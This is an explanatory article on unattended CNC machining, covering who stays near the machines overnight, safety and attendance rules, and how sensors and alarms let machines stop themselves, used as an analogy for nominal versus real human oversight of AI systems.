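# Unattended CNC machining with a person nearby, and how to tell nominal from real human oversight of AI systems

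## What unattended machining is and who stays near the machines

Unattended machining, or lights-out machining, means running computer-controlled machine tools for hours or days with no operator at them. Machine shops do it at night and at weekends to get more parts out of expensive equipment. The building is sometimes empty, but sometimes one person remains, perhaps a watchman or a worker on another job, so the shop can truthfully say that somebody was there.

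Companies that run AI systems similarly say that a human oversees the system. Most of these systems learned their behaviour from data rather than following written rules, and many now act on their own for long stretches. An outsider can rarely tell whether the person beside such a system could do anything about a fault. The machine shop is an easier place to start because the equipment is simple to describe and factories have run machines unattended for more than forty years.

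### How the machine works and what its operator does

A CNC (computer numerical control) machine is a mill, lathe or grinder that cuts parts by following a stored program. On a typical mill, the cutting tool spins and the workpiece is clamped to a table. On a lathe, the workpiece spins and the tool moves along it. The program is a text file of short commands: fetch tool 4 from the magazine, spin at 3,000 revolutions a minute, turn on the cutting fluid. On a mill set to millimetres, the line "G1 X50 F200" moves the tool in a straight line to the 50 mm mark on the X axis at 200 mm a minute. Motors drive the axes, sensors measure their positions, and the controller adjusts the motors until the measured positions match the programmed ones.

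That correction covers only the axes, not the part being cut. If the edge of a lathe tool has worn back by 0.02 mm, the controller still drives the tool to the programmed position, and every shaft comes out 0.04 mm too thick because the error counts on both sides of the diameter. If a blank slips in its clamp, the tool keeps cutting where the blank should be. The basic program can't detect such problems, though shops can add sensors and automatic stops for them.

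In an ordinary shift the operator fills this gap. They load a blank, start the cycle, watch and listen for trouble, take out the finished part, measure it, and type a small correction into the controller when the sizes drift. In between, they replace worn tools, top up the cutting fluid, and clear chips (metal shavings, called swarf in Britain) before they tangle round the tool. *Merging Advances*, a column in the American trade magazine Modern Machine Shop, lists "chips, tools, clearances, maintenance" as the details that can halt production when no employee is there to catch a small problem early.

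Loading is the easiest of these jobs to automate. A bar feeder pushes a long metal bar through the spindle of a lathe, the lathe cuts a part off the end, and the feeder advances the bar for the next one. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) describes Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic valves that tests its jobs on the day shift, then uses bar feeders and parts collectors to run the lathes all night and all weekend. Mills more often use pallets. People clamp blanks onto pallets during the day, and a changer swaps the pallets into the machine in turn. Modern Machine Shop's *Inside the Top Shops Program* (2025) reports that Aerotech Machining in Georgia needs only two operators for a group of three machines with 44 pallets and 400 tools.

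Robots can load parts one at a time. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how the company, a Japanese maker of robots and CNC controllers, does this in its own plant. A camera finds the workpiece, and the robot adjusts its hand to the workpiece's size, grips it and sets it in the machine. When the camera fails to find the workpiece, the system tries again instead of stopping.

Small chores have been slower to automate. When the machine-tool maker Mazak put a robot-loaded lathe into its British factory, its machining manager, Dave Simkin, still had to account for cutting fluid, spare tools and the occasional change of chuck jaws, which grip the workpiece. According to *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008), the factory kept its more complex parts, such as shafts with deep holes where chips may not clear, on a second lathe with an operator. FANUC has since automated both the jaw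 changes and the cutting fluid at the plant described in its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. Measuring is also being automated, and robots at Fabco-Air now carry finished parts to a camera system that checks their dimensions. But at Tsukuba, FANUC still lists visual inspection among the jobs that are difficult to automate.

### Three ways to staff a night shift

People use "unattended" for three different arrangements. In the first, an operator is at the machine, or tends two or three machines within sight and earshot. In the second, someone is elsewhere on the site doing other work, such as patrolling, cleaning, or setting up a different job. In the third, the building is empty, though someone may be on call.

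Real shops fall somewhere between these. *Manufacturing Automation in Japan* is Kemelhor's report on a tour he made in February 1986 as an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. At a Seiko clock plant, he saw lathes that ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The plant occasionally used a few people for tool changes and "general surveillance". They were more than bystanders, since they knew the lathes and had work to do on them, but nobody stood at any one machine.

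A person monitoring an empty shop remotely can also know more about its machines than someone on site. Corey Greenwald, who owns a lights-out shop in Romeo, Michigan, was on a beach with his children one Sunday when he got a phone alert that a particular machine had stopped. He explains in Michigan Public's *Lights-Out Machining* that from there he can look at the machine through a camera, log in, diagnose the problem, recalculate the program and reload it, but somebody has to go in to press start. A watchman ten metres from the same machine could press start but might know only that the noise had changed.

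Greenwald's message came after the machine had stopped, as did the calls at Fabco-Air. In the early days there, an automatic dialler woke an employee when a machine shut down, and the employee drove in to restart it. Operators now check an app and decide whether the trip is worth it. Kevin Cradduck, the director of operations, told Machine Design that he would not go in for a machine with only two hours of work left. Responding to these alerts can save the rest of the night's output, but not a tool or part that was ruined before the machine stopped.

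### The watchman at Yamazaki

The best-known early case is a plant near Nagoya owned by Yamazaki, the Japanese company behind the Mazak brand. Time's *Brave new world at the factory* opens there at midnight, with the building dark and eight-ton castings moving from machine to machine "untouched by human hands". In this account, the only person present is a night watchman patrolling with a flashlight.

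In *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a report for The Times of London that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in November 1981, Hazelhurst describes a plant that ran for eight hours from midnight "without a person on the premises". The company's chief marketing manager told him that six men worked each of the two earlier shifts, where a conventional factory would need 250 a shift.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The marketing manager may have counted only production staff, which would exclude a guard, or the journalists may have described different nights. The company also had a commercial reason to say there were no workers, because its managing director was offering foreign industrialists an unmanned factory for about $20 million. Time's version reads like an eyewitness scene, while Hazelhurst's relies on the company's word. That is some reason, but not a decisive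 one, to believe there was a watchman.

The disagreement shows how loosely people count the person who stays behind, but it is not evidence that the watchman supervised the machining. A technician told Hazelhurst that when something went wrong at night, the computers instructed the robots to repair the defect, and if a robot could not, the computer shut down the line. The watchman had no part in that procedure. He might have mattered a great deal in a fire or a burglary, but the difference between the two accounts does not affect how the factory handled a broken tool.

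*Employees Exit but Work Goes On*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times article, describes Mazak's plant in Florence, Kentucky, as empty from midnight to 8 a.m. The plant's vice president, Fenton Kohler, said that the machines first try to sort a problem out themselves, and "if not, the machine will shut down for the night". A stopped machine stays idle until the morning shift, so the company loses some hours of production. Kohler also said that serious injuries had fallen to almost nothing now that automation did the dangerous jobs. An overnight fault also can't injure anyone if the building is empty.

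His rule works only for problems the machine detects. If a worn tool makes every shaft 0.04 mm too thick and the lathe doesn't measure its shafts, the lathe keeps running, and by morning there may be a full bin of scrap.

Some accounts of empty night shifts come from people other than managers selling automation. At Yamazaki's Minokamo plant, which had about 60 CNC machines and 30 robots, Kemelhor saw a control room with a panel showing the state of every machine on the line. One operator staffed the room on the first and second shifts, and the third shift and Sundays were completely unmanned. The plant still employed about 300 people, 60 of them engineers, so it was unmanned only during those hours.

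### Fanuc's 720 hours

The most commonly cited figure for a long run is Fanuc's 720 hours, or 24 hours a day for 30 days. Kusuda (2008) described the material-handling method behind it in *Direct input and output system*, drawing on an interview with the inventor, Tetsuro Mori. AMT, the American trade association for manufacturing technology, reported in *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021) that Fanuc began lights-out operation in 2001 and that production can run unsupervised for as long as 30 days.

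"Can run" describes a capacity without specifying how often FANUC uses it or who else is on the site. The company's own descriptions are more modest. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* claims unmanned machining "for long hours, including nights and weekends", while workers elsewhere in the company assemble heavy parts alongside robots. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* says the current goal for its sheet-metal plant is to operate for long hours "with minimal staff".

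Others have found a month hard to reach. Mazak's British factory aimed for the same 720 hours, and Simkin remarked in *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* that the number "runs off the lips quite easily" until one understands everything that has to keep going for that long. Seisanzai Japan (2019) reported runs of up to 72 hours at a Japanese machine-tool plant that had automated its cutting oil and chip collection. Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, observed that even where machines do all the direct work, a plant still needs support staff to fix problems.

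### How common it is now

In the mid-1980s, a few large factories practiced unattended machining. Darrow (1986), in *A Survey of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Implementations*, searched the published literature for plants where a host computer and automatic handling linked two or more machine tools. He found 64 such systems in the United States, 59 in Japan and 107 in Western Europe, though not all of them ran without people.

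Small shops already do unattended machining. The most recent figures come from the 2025 Top Shops survey by Modern Machine Shop's publisher, which separates the best-scoring fifth of respondents from the rest. AMT's *Advancing Means Getting Ahead* (2026) reports that 71% of the top shops and 54% of the others perform lights-out or unattended machining. Weighted by group size, that is about 57% overall. AMT's *Job Shops by the Numbers* (2022) gave 58% for an earlier round with more than 400 shops. If that figure covers all respondents, as it appears to, the practice has been common for some years and is not spreading fast.

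These percentages need careful interpretation because the form for Modern Machine Shop's *Top Shops 2025* (2025) has only a single tick-box for "Lights-out or unattended machining", in a list of machining strategies. A shop can tick it whether it lets one long job finish after closing time or runs every weekend. The core questions do not cover how many hours a shop runs unattended or whether anyone stays in the building. The respondents were also magazine subscribers and visitors to trade websites (Modern Machine Shop method note, 2025), so shops interested in new methods are probably over-represented.

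Only 27% of the other shops load parts with robots, while 54% run unattended, so at least half of those unattended shops run without a loading robot. They presumably rely on bar feeders, pallets or long cycles. IMTS, the Chicago machine-tool show, gives lower figures for automation in general, with 37% of small and medium-sized manufacturers using it and a little over 30% of job shops, which make parts to order for other firms. The survey cannot show that unattended running is the reason top shops keep their machines in production 15 hours a day against 8.5 elsewhere, as IMTS says, because a second staffed shift would produce the same number.

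In a sample of keen shops, more than half run machines with no operator at least some of the time. The figures here don't show how many of those shops keep a person nearby, but some workshops have rules that require it.

### Nominal and real oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person is assigned or present but removing them would hardly change what happens when the system fails. It is real when a person can learn of a fault, understand it and stop it before it causes serious harm, and when someone can demonstrate this. Whether oversight is nominal or real depends on the fault. On the evidence from 1981, Yamazaki's watchman was at most a nominal overseer of the machining, though he may have been a real overseer of the building.

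Nominal oversight does damage only when somebody relies on it, for instance by leaving out a sensor because "there's always someone in". The Kentucky plant, by contrast, had no overseer at night, claimed none, and relied on its machines to stop. People can also rely too much on the named human supervisor of an AI system, though some software teams no longer claim to have one and use the phrase "dark factory" for code that no person reviews. For a lathe or an AI system, the first thing to find out is what would change if the nearby person went home.

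## Deciding what the nearby person is there to do

The nearby person may be there to help an injured worker, watch the cutting, respond to a fire, or restart a machine that has stopped. One person can do several of these jobs, but each has its own requirements. What would change if that person went home depends on which jobs they were doing.

| Job | Where the person must be | What they must know | What they must be able to do |
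|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue an injured worker | In the same room, within sight or earshot of the worker | How to stop the machine and whom to call | Stop the machine and get help |
| Watch the cutting | At the machine, or close enough to see and hear it | How this job looks and sounds when it is going well | Recognise a bad cut and stop it |
| Respond to a fire | In view of the places where a fire could start | Where the alarm and extinguishers are, and which fires are too big to fight | Raise the alarm and put out a small fire |
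| Restart a stopped machine | Anywhere from which the trip is worth making | Why the machine stopped | Clear the fault and start the machine again |

A cleaner two bays away could reach an injured worker in seconds without knowing whether a lathe was cutting well. A technician watching by camera from home might diagnose the lathe but could not put out a fire.

### Where the "common practice" claim comes from

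According to one widely read account of unattended machining, shops commonly keep a person near the machine at all times. Its only source for this is a safety manual from about 2017 for a student workshop in St. Louis.

Washington University's *McKelvey Student Machine Shop Safety Instruction Manual* is probably a later edition of the same document. The older title had "SEAS", for School of Engineering and Applied Science, in place of "McKelvey", and the university renamed that school after James McKelvey in 2019. If the older edition had the same rules, the reference does not support the claim. The university tells students "Never leave a machine running unattended" and repeats this in its procedures for the mill, the lathe and the bandsaw. The manual has procedures for 15 kinds of equipment, including the air compressor, but its contents list includes no CNC machine.

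Washington University has a separate rule against working alone. When no professional staff are in, a trained student monitor must be present before anyone starts work. Together the two rules put at least two people in the room, one running the machine and one looking out for that person. The monitor is there to protect the operator, and unattended machining removes the operator, so it would be a mistake to reduce the rules to "someone is always near the machine".

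These workshops also seem to ban unattended running more to prevent injuries than to avoid spoiled parts. Washington University lists only injury hazards for its mill and lathe, such as entanglement, flying debris and burns. The University of California's *Student, Faculty and Staff Shop Safety Rules* (2019) list the ban under "Personal Safety".

Similar bans exist outside student workshops. Western Illinois University's *Machine Shop Safety Rules*, which apply to its facilities staff, forbid leaving any machine unattended while it is in motion. CIMCO, which makes CNC machining software, includes "Never leave a running machine untended" in its *General Safety Practices*. But more than half of the shops in the 2025 Top Shops survey run machines unattended at least some of the time, so safety rules are poor evidence of what the industry does.

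A count of shops that keep someone in the building would be better evidence, but the core questions of that survey do not cover it. In accounts of individual plants, Seiko kept a few people near its lathes, while Mazak's Kentucky plant and the third shift at Minokamo had nobody. Richardson (2023), in *The Secrets to Implementing Lights-Out Machining*, recommends keeping at least one operator on the night shift, "even if they end up not having to do anything". He is a product manager at ANCA, which makes tool-grinding machines, and he argues that one wage is a small cost compared with the extra output. This is a supplier's advice, and he gives no figure for how many customers follow it. It is therefore wrong to say that shops always keep someone nearby, and unproven that they commonly do.

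### Partners and monitors

Carnegie Mellon's guideline *Machine Shop Safety* (2012, revised 2022) distinguishes two roles that might both count as "someone nearby". A partner is a fellow student trained in the shop's safety rules. Partners are there so that nobody works alone, and their duty is to "summon help should an incident arise". A monitor is a student worker, such as a teaching assistant, whom the shop manager has approved to supervise the work. Monitors enforce the safety rules, teach people to use the machines, and report to the people who run the shop.

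Students at Carnegie Mellon normally work under a monitor or a member of staff. Those with approval may work "unsupervised", but only with a partner present. The university therefore counts work as unsupervised even when a second trained person is in the room. A watchman beside a row of lathes is at best in the partner's position, and he may not have had the partner's training.

Partners can still intervene in some ways. Carnegie Mellon expects anyone in the shop to stop a person who is working unsafely, if they can do so without danger, and it teaches students about the emergency stop buttons. But a partner can do this without knowing whether a tool is worn or a part is the right size.

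Carnegie Mellon also forbids unattended running, but it allows exceptions with the shop manager's prior approval. The guideline does not specify what sensors such a run needs or how long it may last. The university also requires two people in the shop whenever machine equipment is in use. That rule might still apply, although an unattended run has no operator for the partner to look after. The conditions for members of student organisations who want to work before 8 a.m. or after 11 p.m. are much more detailed. These students need a permit that names the partner, equipment, materials and work area, and that expires within a week.

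Other workshops leave the partner's job vaguer. Tufts University's *General Policies* tell students to follow the buddy system by "always having someone nearby for safety and support". "Support" could mean calling an ambulance or holding the other end of a long bar, so two students could agree to be buddies with different ideas of what they had promised.

US workplace rules are stricter when a welder has to enter a tank or boiler through a manhole. Under eCFR's *§ 1910.252 General requirements*, the federal government's general welding rules, the employer must station an attendant outside to watch the welder at all times. The attendant must be able to carry out a rescue procedure planned in advance. Calling for help might be too slow for a welder who has collapsed inside, so this attendant needs more preparation than a Carnegie Mellon partner.

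### Watching the cutting

Washington University tells students to listen to the machine they are using and to turn it off if it doesn't sound right. That is easy for someone who has been running the job all afternoon but harder for someone who walks past at midnight, because a heavy cut in steel can sound alarming when nothing is wrong, and a worn tool may make no unusual noise.

Operators also correct small problems without mentioning them. Richardson warns that a quirk an operator "just handles on the go" can become a real problem once nobody is supervising the machine, and he advises managers to have staff report even the smallest issues before a shop starts running unattended. A door that needs a push to close or a chip conveyor that sticks every few hours may never appear in the written instructions, and a replacement who knows only those instructions cannot watch the machine as well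 as its usual operator.

A manufacturer may leave monitoring to the machine's owner. The manual for one CNC machine built since 2019 describes such machines as designed to run unattended, but warns that leaving the process unmonitored may be unsafe. It makes the shop owner responsible for monitoring and advises having a specialist install monitoring tools before any unattended run. It particularly emphasizes equipment that can detect a problem and act immediately without a person.

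Following the manual is different from keeping someone nearby. A shop could follow it with nobody in the building, and having a person ten metres away would not be enough to comply. If the owner installs no monitoring and assumes that the night guard will notice trouble, nobody has the job of watching the cutting.

### Responding to a fire

Fires can start at a machine with no operator. Some shops use cutting oil, which hot chips or a broken tool can ignite, and some metals also burn. Tufts warns users of its workshop that magnesium chips can burn "with great intensity". Unlike a bad cut, a fire may be obvious to someone who knows nothing about machining, so a guard or cleaner with a little training can help.

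Fire watching during welding is a detailed model for the nearby person's job. US employers must provide fire watchers during welding and torch cutting wherever more than a minor fire might develop. They must also provide them if appreciable combustible material is within 35 feet (10.7 m) of the work, or is farther away but easily ignited by sparks. The same applies if wall or floor openings within 35 feet expose combustible material on the other side.

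As of August 2026, the federal text requires fire watchers to have extinguishing equipment readily available and be trained to use it. They must know how to sound the alarm and must watch all the exposed areas. They may try to put out a fire only when it is obviously within the capacity of their equipment. They must keep watching for at least half an hour after the work ends, to catch anything still smouldering. J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance guidance, adds that many employers keep watching for an hour and that insurers may require it.

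The best place to stand may be some distance from the work. If someone is welding on a metal wall and the combustible material behind it can't be moved, the employer must put a fire watch on the far side, where heat passing through could ignite it. In a machine shop, the place to watch might be a chip bin or an extraction duct.

Fire watchers do not replace automatic protection. In a building with sprinklers, the same rules prohibit welding and torch cutting while the sprinklers are impaired, even if someone is watching. The CNC manual also calls for a suitable fire suppression system wherever the material being cut creates a fire risk.

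A shop that applied the welding standard to unattended machining would need someone on watch for the whole run and for half an hour afterwards. A guard who passes the machines once an hour falls well short of that. His patrol has some value, because he might find a fire before anyone outside the building did, but the shop shouldn't call it a fire watch.

### Restarting a stopped machine

Once a machine has stopped without causing further damage, the remaining loss is production time. Yamafuji called the support staff who deal with such trouble "a human island" in an otherwise automated plant. He described minor stoppages of automatic assembly lines, caused by faults in feeding parts, as one of the most frequent and serious troubles. He investigated these faults at one plant in each of seven companies, then ran simulations and experiments on a pilot plant. He concluded that intelligent robots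 could replace the support staff.

Yamafuji studied assembly, where feeding trouble may cause a bigger share of stoppages than in machining. A pilot plant is also an easier setting than a factory with years of wear and a changing mix of products. But his description of the support staff's job fits a machine shop well. They are there to get production going again, and they can do that without having watched beforehand.

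The nearby person does need to know why the machine stopped before restarting it. If a drill has broken off in a hole, the next tool to enter that hole will probably break too. One person can diagnose the problem while another does the physical work, as happens at Greenwald's shop in Michigan.

Restarting is also the job that can most safely wait until morning, as it did at Mazak's Kentucky plant. A shop that keeps a person overnight only for restarts can work out whether the saved production covers the wage, but it can't do the same calculation for rescue or fire, where someone may die if nobody is there.

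A person kept nearby to restart machines may need someone to rescue them. Clearing a jam means reaching into a machine that can cut or crush. Washington University requires students to bring a mill to a full stop before they clear chips, and Carnegie Mellon requires people to power a machine down fully before they adjust or repair it. A technician who takes those precautions at 3 a.m. in an otherwise empty building is still working alone, so the shop needs either a second person or a rule that the technician leaves certain faults until morning.

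### How US rules define attendance

Workshop rules seldom define "nearby" or "unattended", but US regulators have defined attendance precisely for some other hazards. The strictest example covers trucks carrying the more dangerous classes of explosives. The driver or a qualified representative of the carrier must attend the truck at all times, except in certain places such as the carrier's own property. According to FindLaw's text of the rule, current to January 2025, the person in charge must either be on board, awake and out of the sleeper berth, or be within 100 feet (30 m) of the truck with an unobstructed view of it.

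The rule also limits who can stand in for the driver. The carrier must have designated the person to attend the vehicle, and that person must know the nature of the hazardous materials on board and have been instructed in the emergency procedures. They must also have the authority, means and ability to move the truck, so someone who can see it but cannot drive it does not qualify.

Under the federal guidance in J. J. Keller's *Attendance and surveillance of motor vehicles* (2022), a fuel-stop operator can serve as the qualified representative if they can perform the required functions. Video monitors can help satisfy the rule, but someone has to watch them continuously. That person must also be within 100 feet of the truck, have an unobstructed view of it, and be able to go to it immediately, because the attendant must be able to respond at once in an emergency. By that standard, Greenwald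 was not attending his machines from the beach, no matter how much he could see on the camera.

Rules for other hazards are more permissive about remote watching. People who supervise the loading or unloading of hazardous cargo tanks must normally have the authority and the means to move the tank, but those observing by electronic surveillance are exempt from this requirement, according to a J. J. Keller summary of the rules. They must still know what the material is and what to do in an emergency. Regulators can therefore let one person watch for problems and another act on them, but this depends on the two being able to reach each other.

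The forklift rule uses a shorter distance. *OSHA powered industrial truck standard*, in the trade magazine ISHN, reproduces wording under which a forklift is unattended when the operator is 25 feet (7.6 m) or more away, even if they can still see it, or whenever they leave it and cannot see it. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists an interpretation whose title describes a truck as "not unattended if still in view by the nearby operator". For a forklift, then, "nearby" means less than 25 feet away and in view.

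A forklift driver may go farther than that, but must first lower the forks fully, put the controls in neutral, shut off the power, set the brakes and, on a slope, block the wheels. Nobody can switch off a load of explosives, which helps explain why the explosives rule requires a person. A shop could switch off a CNC machine at closing time, but it would lose the night's production. To keep cutting with nobody there, the machine must be able to shut itself down when something goes wrong.

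The distances do not apply to machine tools. Someone 25 feet from a lathe may be close enough to help an injured colleague but much too far away to prevent a collision between the tool and the chuck. But a shop can use the same headings to write down what its nearby person is there to do. It might require a night technician to stay awake in the machining hall from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., with machines 3 to 5 in view and an extinguisher within reach. It might also authorize them to stop any of the three machines and require them to stay for half an hour after the last cut.

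An entry like that makes gaps easy to find. If the technician also has to receive deliveries at the other end of the building, nobody is watching the machines during a delivery. Yamazaki's watchman would have met very few of the entry's requirements. He was awake but patrolling a large plant, so any given machine was probably out of his view for most of the night. Neither account of the factory mentions that he had authority to stop a machine.

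## Making the machine detect its own faults and stop

Preparing a machine to run overnight takes up part of the day before. Someone has to choose a job, show that it runs without help, load enough tools to last the night, and set the limits at which the machine will stop.

### Choosing the job and proving it by day

In Modern Machine Shop's *3 Mindset Changes for Lights-Out CNC Machining*, staff at Matsuura, which makes pallet-fed mills, advise owners to run their simplest parts at night, even on their most expensive machine, and to keep any job with uncertainties for the day. Production Machining's *Lights-Out Machining Requires 'Dimming the Lights'* seems to disagree. It favours complex shapes because they take a long time to cut, so the machine needs fewer new blanks. Both call for a predictable process, so an intricate brass part that has run for a month without trouble may be a better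 choice than a plain one in an unfamiliar steel.

Very tight tolerances are a reason to keep a job on the day shift. Production Machining reports that an operator generally has to track the drift in part size when tolerances are tighter than about ±0.0003 inch (0.008 mm). The worn lathe tool made every shaft 0.04 mm too thick, which is five times that tolerance.

The shop then has to prove the job. CNCCookbook, a website for CNC users, advises in its guide to lights-out manufacturing that a job should first run successfully more than once on a fully staffed shift. If anyone changes the program after that, the job goes back to the day shift. One shop began by leaving only the last tool of a proven job, a cut of a little over an hour, to finish unattended, and staff watched the cut start before they went home. During the proving runs, the day shift also records how fast the tools wear and when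 part sizes need correcting, and the shop uses those records to set its limits for the night.

Many shops also slow the machine down. CNCCookbook suggests cutting the spindle speed by about 20%, and describes a shop that wired up a switch so that its programs would do this only at night. This can greatly reduce the number of parts made. If a part takes six minutes, all of it cutting, and the feed slows in proportion, the cycle grows to seven and a half minutes, so an eight-hour night yields 64 parts instead of 80. Slowing down then increases output only if it prevents stoppages that would have lost more than 16 parts a night on average, although the shop also saves on tools and scrap.

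A calculation from CNCCookbook shows why this preparation matters. Suppose eight different faults can each stop a job, and each occurs on one night in 20. The chance that none occurs on a given night is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%, so about a third of the runs fail. To succeed on 95% of nights, the shop would have to reduce each fault to about one night in 156. The calculation treats the faults as independent, but in practice one can cause another, as when a shortage of cutting fluid wears out a drill.

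### Limiting tool life and loading spares

The controller can track how long each tool has been cutting and, at a set limit, replace it with an identical one from the magazine. This is one reason machines that run unattended have large magazines, such as the 400-tool magazine at Aerotech Machining.

Choosing the limit is hard because identical tools do not last equally long. In *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming*, Silva, de Araújo and colleagues (2026) drilled iron plates with 17 carbide drills of the same 4 mm size until each drill failed. The first to fail lasted 18 holes and the best lasted 107. Nine of the 17 had failed by hole 30.

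A limit of 17 holes would have taken all of those drills out of use before they failed. It would also have wasted 84% of the longest-lasting drill's life, and a night of 80 one-hole parts would have needed five drills. Even then, the next box might contain a drill that fails at hole 12. Drills would last longer under gentler cutting conditions, but the shop would still have to allow for the variation between them. Life limits make breakages rarer, but the machine still needs a way to detect those that happen.

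### Watching the load on the spindle

The spindle motor draws more power when the cutting gets harder. A blunt drill usually raises the power, a collision makes it jump, and a snapped drill may drop it to almost nothing because the stub is turning in air. The shop can therefore set upper and lower limits and have the machine stop when the power crosses either.

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Tool Condition Monitoring*, by Kelly and O'Donnell (about 2007), describes several refinements. A monitor can apply different limits at different stages of the cycle, or record the power curve of a good cycle and allow a band on either side of it. It can also react to how fast the signal changes. To detect wear, it can measure the area under the power curve for each part and compare it with a preset limit. Power sensors were then the most common type in commercial monitors, partly because they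 were cheap and easy to add to an existing machine. *An Open-Source, Autonomous Platform for High-Resolution Energy Monitoring in Manufacturing* (2026) similarly attributes their popularity to not needing an extra sensor in the cutting area.

But the load is only an indirect sign of the tool's condition. A hard patch in the metal can raise it while the tool is sound. A very small drill may add so little to the power needed to turn a big spindle that the power hardly changes when the drill breaks. Slight wear may also hardly change the power, even when it is enough to spoil the parts. Short spikes are easy to miss without fast meters, which are expensive. A load limit also acts only after contact, so it can reduce the damage from a collision but can't prevent the collision.

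### Measuring the tool and the part

A more direct method is to measure the tool itself. After a cut, the machine moves the tool to a sensor at a known position. If the tip isn't where it should be, the tool has broken, and the machine can switch to a spare or halt the job. CNCCookbook notes that the same measurement can correct for wear and detect a tool that wobbles because a chip is trapped in its holder. A simple length check can miss a chipped edge on a drill.

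Kelly and O'Donnell point out that direct checks are accurate but usually possible only between operations, so they find a break after it has happened. Their place in the program therefore matters. *Broken tool detection with machine vision*, a post on a hobbyist forum, considers a job in which a tap threads each drilled hole. If the drill breaks, a check at the end of the part would find two ruined tools, but a check right after the drilling would save the tap.

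The machine can also measure the part with a touch probe in the spindle. It moves the probe until it touches a finished surface, then compares the position with the drawing. If the part is slightly large, the controller can correct the next cut, as the operator does by day. Probing finds errors only on the surfaces it is programmed to touch. It can also miss errors in the machine's axes, because the same axes position both the tool and the probe.

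A probe inside a lathe can't detect damage that happens after the part leaves it. Modern Machine Shop's *In Lights-Out Machining, Part Loading Is Not the Problem* describes a Minnesota shop, Precision Tool Technologies, whose lathe cut brass parts correctly and then dropped them into a bin, where they dented one another. The shop solved the problem with a bin of water covered in ground plastic, which catches each part and lets it sink slowly.

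### A drill that breaks on part 21

At full speed, the job with the six-minute cycle makes 80 parts in eight hours. If a drill breaks during part 21, that part and every later one will lack a hole until the drill is replaced. The outcome depends on how often the machine checks the drill and whether it has a spare. For now, the figures ignore the time the checks take.

| When the machine checks | Bad parts | Good parts by morning, with no spare drill | Good parts by morning, with a spare drill |
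|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| After every tenth part | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| After every part | 1 | 20 | 79 |

The checks save metal, and they mean nobody has to sort through a bin of 80 parts in the morning. But without a spare drill to switch to, the shop still gets only 20 good parts, however often the machine checks.

With a check after every tenth part, part 21 is the worst time for the drill to break, because the machine has just passed the check on part 20 and the next check comes after part 30. If the drill had broken on part 30, only one part would have been bad.

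Checking also takes time. If each check takes 30 seconds, output on a trouble-free night falls from 80 parts to 73 when every part is checked, and to 79 when every tenth part is checked. If a drill breaks on part 21 and a spare is loaded, checking every part gives 72 good parts and checking every tenth gives 69. Checking every part therefore gains three parts on a night with a break and loses six on a night without one, so it raises average output only if a drill breaks on more than two nights in three. If each blank is an expensive casting, saving nine more blanks on a bad night could easily outweigh the lost time. A shop can also look for a quicker check, since touching off one drill may take much less than 30 seconds.

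### Keeping fluid on the cut and chips out of it

Precision Tool staffs one shift, five days a week, and aims to keep its machines producing for all 168 hours of the week. Its owner, Jim Goerges, told Modern Machine Shop that coolant was the hardest problem. On an ordinary shift people top up each tank with buckets, but between Friday night and Monday morning the level falls a long way. The shop first tried hoses that added coolant at timed intervals, and a plan based on an indoor sprinkler system, but Goerges said everything they tried "just ended in a lot of coolant on the floor."

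An optical sensor on each machine worked. It monitors the surface of the fluid and triggers a refill from a central supply when the level drops too far. A timer, by contrast, adds fluid whether the tank needs it or not.

A full tank doesn't guarantee that fluid is reaching the cut, because the pump may have failed or the filter clogged. CNCCookbook suggests measuring the pressure on both sides of the filter and stopping the job if the difference grows too large. DGUV's *Machine Tool Fire and Explosion Prevention and Protection* (2009), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, lists pressure switches, flow sensors and the pump motor's current as ways to monitor the supply. All of these could still give normal readings if someone had knocked the nozzle and the jet was missing the drill.

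Chips are harder to monitor, so Precision Tool concentrates on preventing trouble. It programs its cuts to produce fine chips that fall away easily, even when this takes longer, and its chip bins look as if they hold coarse dust. Jared Goerges, who lives closest to the shop, made only a few unplanned visits in a year, one because chips had built up despite this and the others because bar feeders had run out of material. The shop was about to start selling its fluid system when it gave this account, so it had a reason to present the results well.

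### Deciding what each alarm should stop

The machine can correct some faults itself, by refilling the tank when fluid is low or replacing a worn-out tool with a spare. For other faults, the more harm the next few minutes could do, the sooner the machine has to stop. DGUV's guide has the machine finish its current cycle and then stop if the oil mist extractor develops a fault. If the supply of cutting fluid fails, the machine must immediately pull the tool away from the workpiece and shut down the drives, because a tool cutting dry can soon get hot enough to start a fire.

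False alarms complicate the choice because one at night can leave the machine idle until morning. By day, an operator can look at the tool and press start, which may take a minute. If a machine checks each of the 80 parts it makes overnight, and one check in 100 wrongly reports a fault, the chance of getting through the night without a false stop is 45%. With one false report in 1,000 checks, the chance rises to 92%.

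Kelly and O'Donnell cited several studies which found that companies had switched off most of the tool monitors they had bought, mainly because of false alarms. They also cited a 1999 survey in which fewer than 40% of users were satisfied. These findings are too old to describe today's equipment, but false alarms still occur. A sound-based monitor tested by Silva and colleagues warned of all 17 drill failures, but it also raised an alarm on eight of the drills during the first half of their lives. In tests at one company's plant, better set-up and training could have prevented a large share of the false alarms. A shop that switches a monitor off and forgets about it is worse off than one that never bought it, because people may still be relying on it.

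Kelly and O'Donnell propose borrowing a method from weather forecasting. The monitor estimates the probability that the tool is broken, rather than reporting only that it is or isn't. The shop then compares the cost of stopping, C, with the loss from carrying on with a broken tool, L. In the simplest case, stopping is worthwhile when the probability is greater than C divided by L. If a stop costs $500 in lost production and carrying on would ruin $1,000 worth of cast-iron pump housings, the machine should stop only when the probability of a break is above 50%. If carrying on would ruin a $50,000 aircraft engine component, the threshold falls to 1%.

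By this reasoning, limits that suit the day shift may be wrong for the night, when C is much higher because nobody is there to restart the machine. C also falls as the night goes on, because a false stop at 11 p.m. loses more production than one at 5 a.m. A shop can avoid part of the dilemma by having the machine measure the tool after a doubtful load alarm and carry on if the tool is whole. But if the possible loss includes the building, almost any credible alarm justifies a stop.

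### The insurers' conditions for spark erosion

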